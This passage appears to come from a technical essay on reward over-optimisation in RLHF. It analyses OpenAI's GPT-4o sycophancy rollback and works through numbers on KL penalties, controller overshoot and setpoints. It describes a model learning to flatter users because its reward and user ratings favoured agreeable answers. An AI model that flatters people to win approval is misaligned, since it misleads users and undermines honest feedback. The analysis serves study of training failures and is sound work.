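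Before the release, the model did well on the standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that measured sycophancy and decided to launch because the other results were good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

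This was over-optimisation rather than overshoot, because the behaviour was bad even though the measurements were good. OpenAI describes no measured quantity that passed a target, and more careful tuning of a controller would not have revealed the problem. The user trial was not an independent check because it shared a bias with the new reward. People tend to like agreeable answers in the moment, whether they are rating them for training or trying out a new model.

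The rollback is clear evidence that the measure of quality was flawed, but weaker evidence that quality peaked and then fell during training. Over-optimisation in the strict sense means that quality declines as the score keeps rising, and OpenAI published no record of quality or score during training. Because the company had changed the reward, the new mixture may have favoured flattery from the first update, with no early period of improvement.

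One could also see the weakened main signal as a control problem. That signal had helped hold flattery in check, and a Lagrange multiplier might have strengthened it when flattery increased. But the multiplier would have needed a measurement of sycophancy as its error signal, which OpenAI lacked. The company has since said it is adding such an evaluation to its release process.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains that if an unwanted trait is more common among the original model's high-scoring answers, stronger optimisation makes it more common overall. Suppose 10% of the original answers are flattering and the reward model scores those one point higher than the rest. By the formula for the best policy, the share of flattering answers rises to 23% at β = 1, 45% at β = 0.5 and 94% at β = 0.2. The last policy has drifted only about 2 nats from the original model, so a controller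 with a target of 8 nats would still be lowering the penalty.

### When overshoot carries a run past the peak

Better control is still useful once a developer has a sound setpoint. In the simplified model of the adaptive KL penalty, the KL divergence overshot its target of 8 nats and peaked at 15.1 nats before the controller brought it back down. On the curve with a = 1 and b = 0.5, the true reward would be 1.36 at the target and 1.25 at the peak, so a developer who stopped the run at the peak would deploy a worse policy than one at the target.

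Choosing the checkpoint with the highest reward model score could make this more likely, because that score may come from the middle of the overshoot.

The damage may also outlast the overshoot. On the curve, quality depends only on the KL divergence, so a policy that returns to 8 nats would recover everything it lost. Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty but did not test a policy that drifts far away and comes back. A policy that loses most of its entropy while drifting may not regain its variety when a stronger penalty pulls it back.

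How much precise control helps depends on how sharply the true reward peaks. On the example curve, a poor controller that lets the KL divergence swing between 4 and 12 nats always stays within 4% of the best true reward, while a perfect controller set to 16 nats stays 10% below it, so finding the right setpoint matters more here than tuning the gains. Moskovitz and colleagues found less room for error in their targets for the reward scores. Setting both targets 10% too low made the evaluation score level off early, and setting them 10% too high led to over-optimisation, so a controller that missed the correct values by that much would also have lost part of the benefit.
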